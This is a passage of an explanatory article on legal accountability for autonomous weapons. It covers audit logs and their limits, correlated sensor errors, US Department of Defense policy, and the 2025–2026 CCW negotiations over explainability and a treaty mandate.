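Engineers and commanders choose among these arrangements long before the flight, and their choice determines at which points, if any, a person makes a decision. Oktenli writes that a commander can't "retroactively locate a human decision that the architecture never required". He therefore wants the Article 36 reviewer to be able to identify, before the system flies, where a person exercises judgement in each mode of operation. If the reviewer can't do this, an explanation of the swarm's behaviour doesn't make up for it. The same is true of the delivery drone, whose company had decided that software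 would choose the landing site if the link dropped.

Some groups of drones don't raise the problem. In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with roughly 100 drones, but each reportedly had its own pilot, so investigators could in principle ask each pilot what they had decided.

### Why a perfect record can still be wrong

Oktenli thinks every autonomous weapon should keep a complete record that nobody can alter without leaving signs. The record could show when the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its conclusion, what led to that conclusion, and whether the system switched between conclusions before settling on one. A legal adviser could use the record to test an attack against the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

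A drone's records can't show whether what it observed was true. If an enemy fed a swarm slightly false data over several weeks, the records would still agree with one another and the probabilities would look orderly, because the system would have processed the false data correctly.

Agreement between drones can be misleading even without an enemy. Suppose each of three drones mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one 5% of the time, and they attack only if all three agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

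$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or one in 8,000. If they share a detector and see the lorry from the same side, they may all be wrong together, and the chance could be close to one in 20. The log would show three confident, matching classifications in both cases.

Oktenli concludes that armies have a separate duty to check the integrity of the data. Investigators would need to compare the data with evidence from outside the swarm, such as satellite images or witness accounts. If a commander relied on false data that a careful person would have believed, the record of that data can still support the commander's defence in court, just as it might for a human pilot whom the enemy had deceived.

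### American policy

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Salmanowitz objected in 2018 that nobody could tell how much human influence was appropriate. The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

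In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One is that systems should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant staff should understand the technology and how it was developed, and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This principle applies to the people who build and use a weapon. It doesn't require the weapon to produce a reason for each attack, or give anyone outside the department a right to see the documents.

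Both policies predate the current administration, which has been more hostile to restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its products, including a ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes this as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That is a prediction by a group that campaigns for a ban on such weapons, and the directive is not changed by a contract dispute. But the word "appropriate" leaves so much to officials' judgement that practice could change greatly without any change to the wording.

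The United States has also become less willing to discuss the subject at the UN. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one the next time, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

### From "explainability" to "can be understood"

Oktenli thinks the existing law is adequate if states apply it earlier, when they design a system. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the law relies too heavily on individual intent and wants new duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. States have had a similar disagreement for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus.

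The experts' December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should use realistic tests and training to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. It calls for understandable interfaces but doesn't mention explainability. It also calls for effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may have been illegal.

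A later draft, from July 2026, included a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC saw this as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, since people can't limit effects they can't predict.

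Some governments objected that these weren't agreed legal terms and had no shared meaning. On 3 September, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision. According to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said it is difficult to ensure an understanding, so the text would instead ensure that something "can be understood".

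Requiring only that commanders can understand a drone, rather than that they do, moves the duty from people to the weapon. A state has to train commanders, and perhaps test them, to ensure that they understand a drone. If it only has to ensure that they can, a good manual might be enough. A commander could then launch the drone without opening the manual, and the weapon would still meet the requirement.

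The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another unofficial transcript, records In den Bosch later saying that the report's measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of such weapons in different circumstances. It also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

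Türkiye said in the closing session, according to a United Nations transcript, that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This is understandable, because an enemy could use the code to defeat the weapon. But withholding this material would also prevent outside experts from rerunning the detector after an attack, which is the most useful thing they could do with a delivery drone.

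### Rules that wreckage can prove

The ICRC proposed two further rules that would depend much less on understanding the software. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The second rule would have made the Zaporizhzhia case much simpler. An army might argue that a petrol station is a lawful target because soldiers refuel there, but that would make it military by use, not by nature. If investigators found an autonomous drone with a petrol station set as its destination and software for recognising propane tanks, they could prove a breach from the wreckage, without knowing what the drone detected in its last seconds or what its operators intended.

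Even under such a rule, a detector built only for tanks could mistake a tractor for one, and investigators would have to find out how often it did. States that see military advantages in these weapons would also give up more under this rule than under a duty to make the weapons understandable. The experts' December draft limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but the July draft did not include that restriction.

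### The November conference

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. Most participating governments wanted a binding treaty, arguing that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

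The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had also said that the weapons could significantly reduce the harm war does, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. Some of these weapons may turn out to reduce harm, but outsiders could confirm this only with the kind of test results and records that neither country wants a treaty to require.

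In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording of the proposed mandate weakened during the last night of the conference. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the other phrase was gone. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but Jurist also reports that the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

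The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW could avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but it would bind those countries only if they joined.
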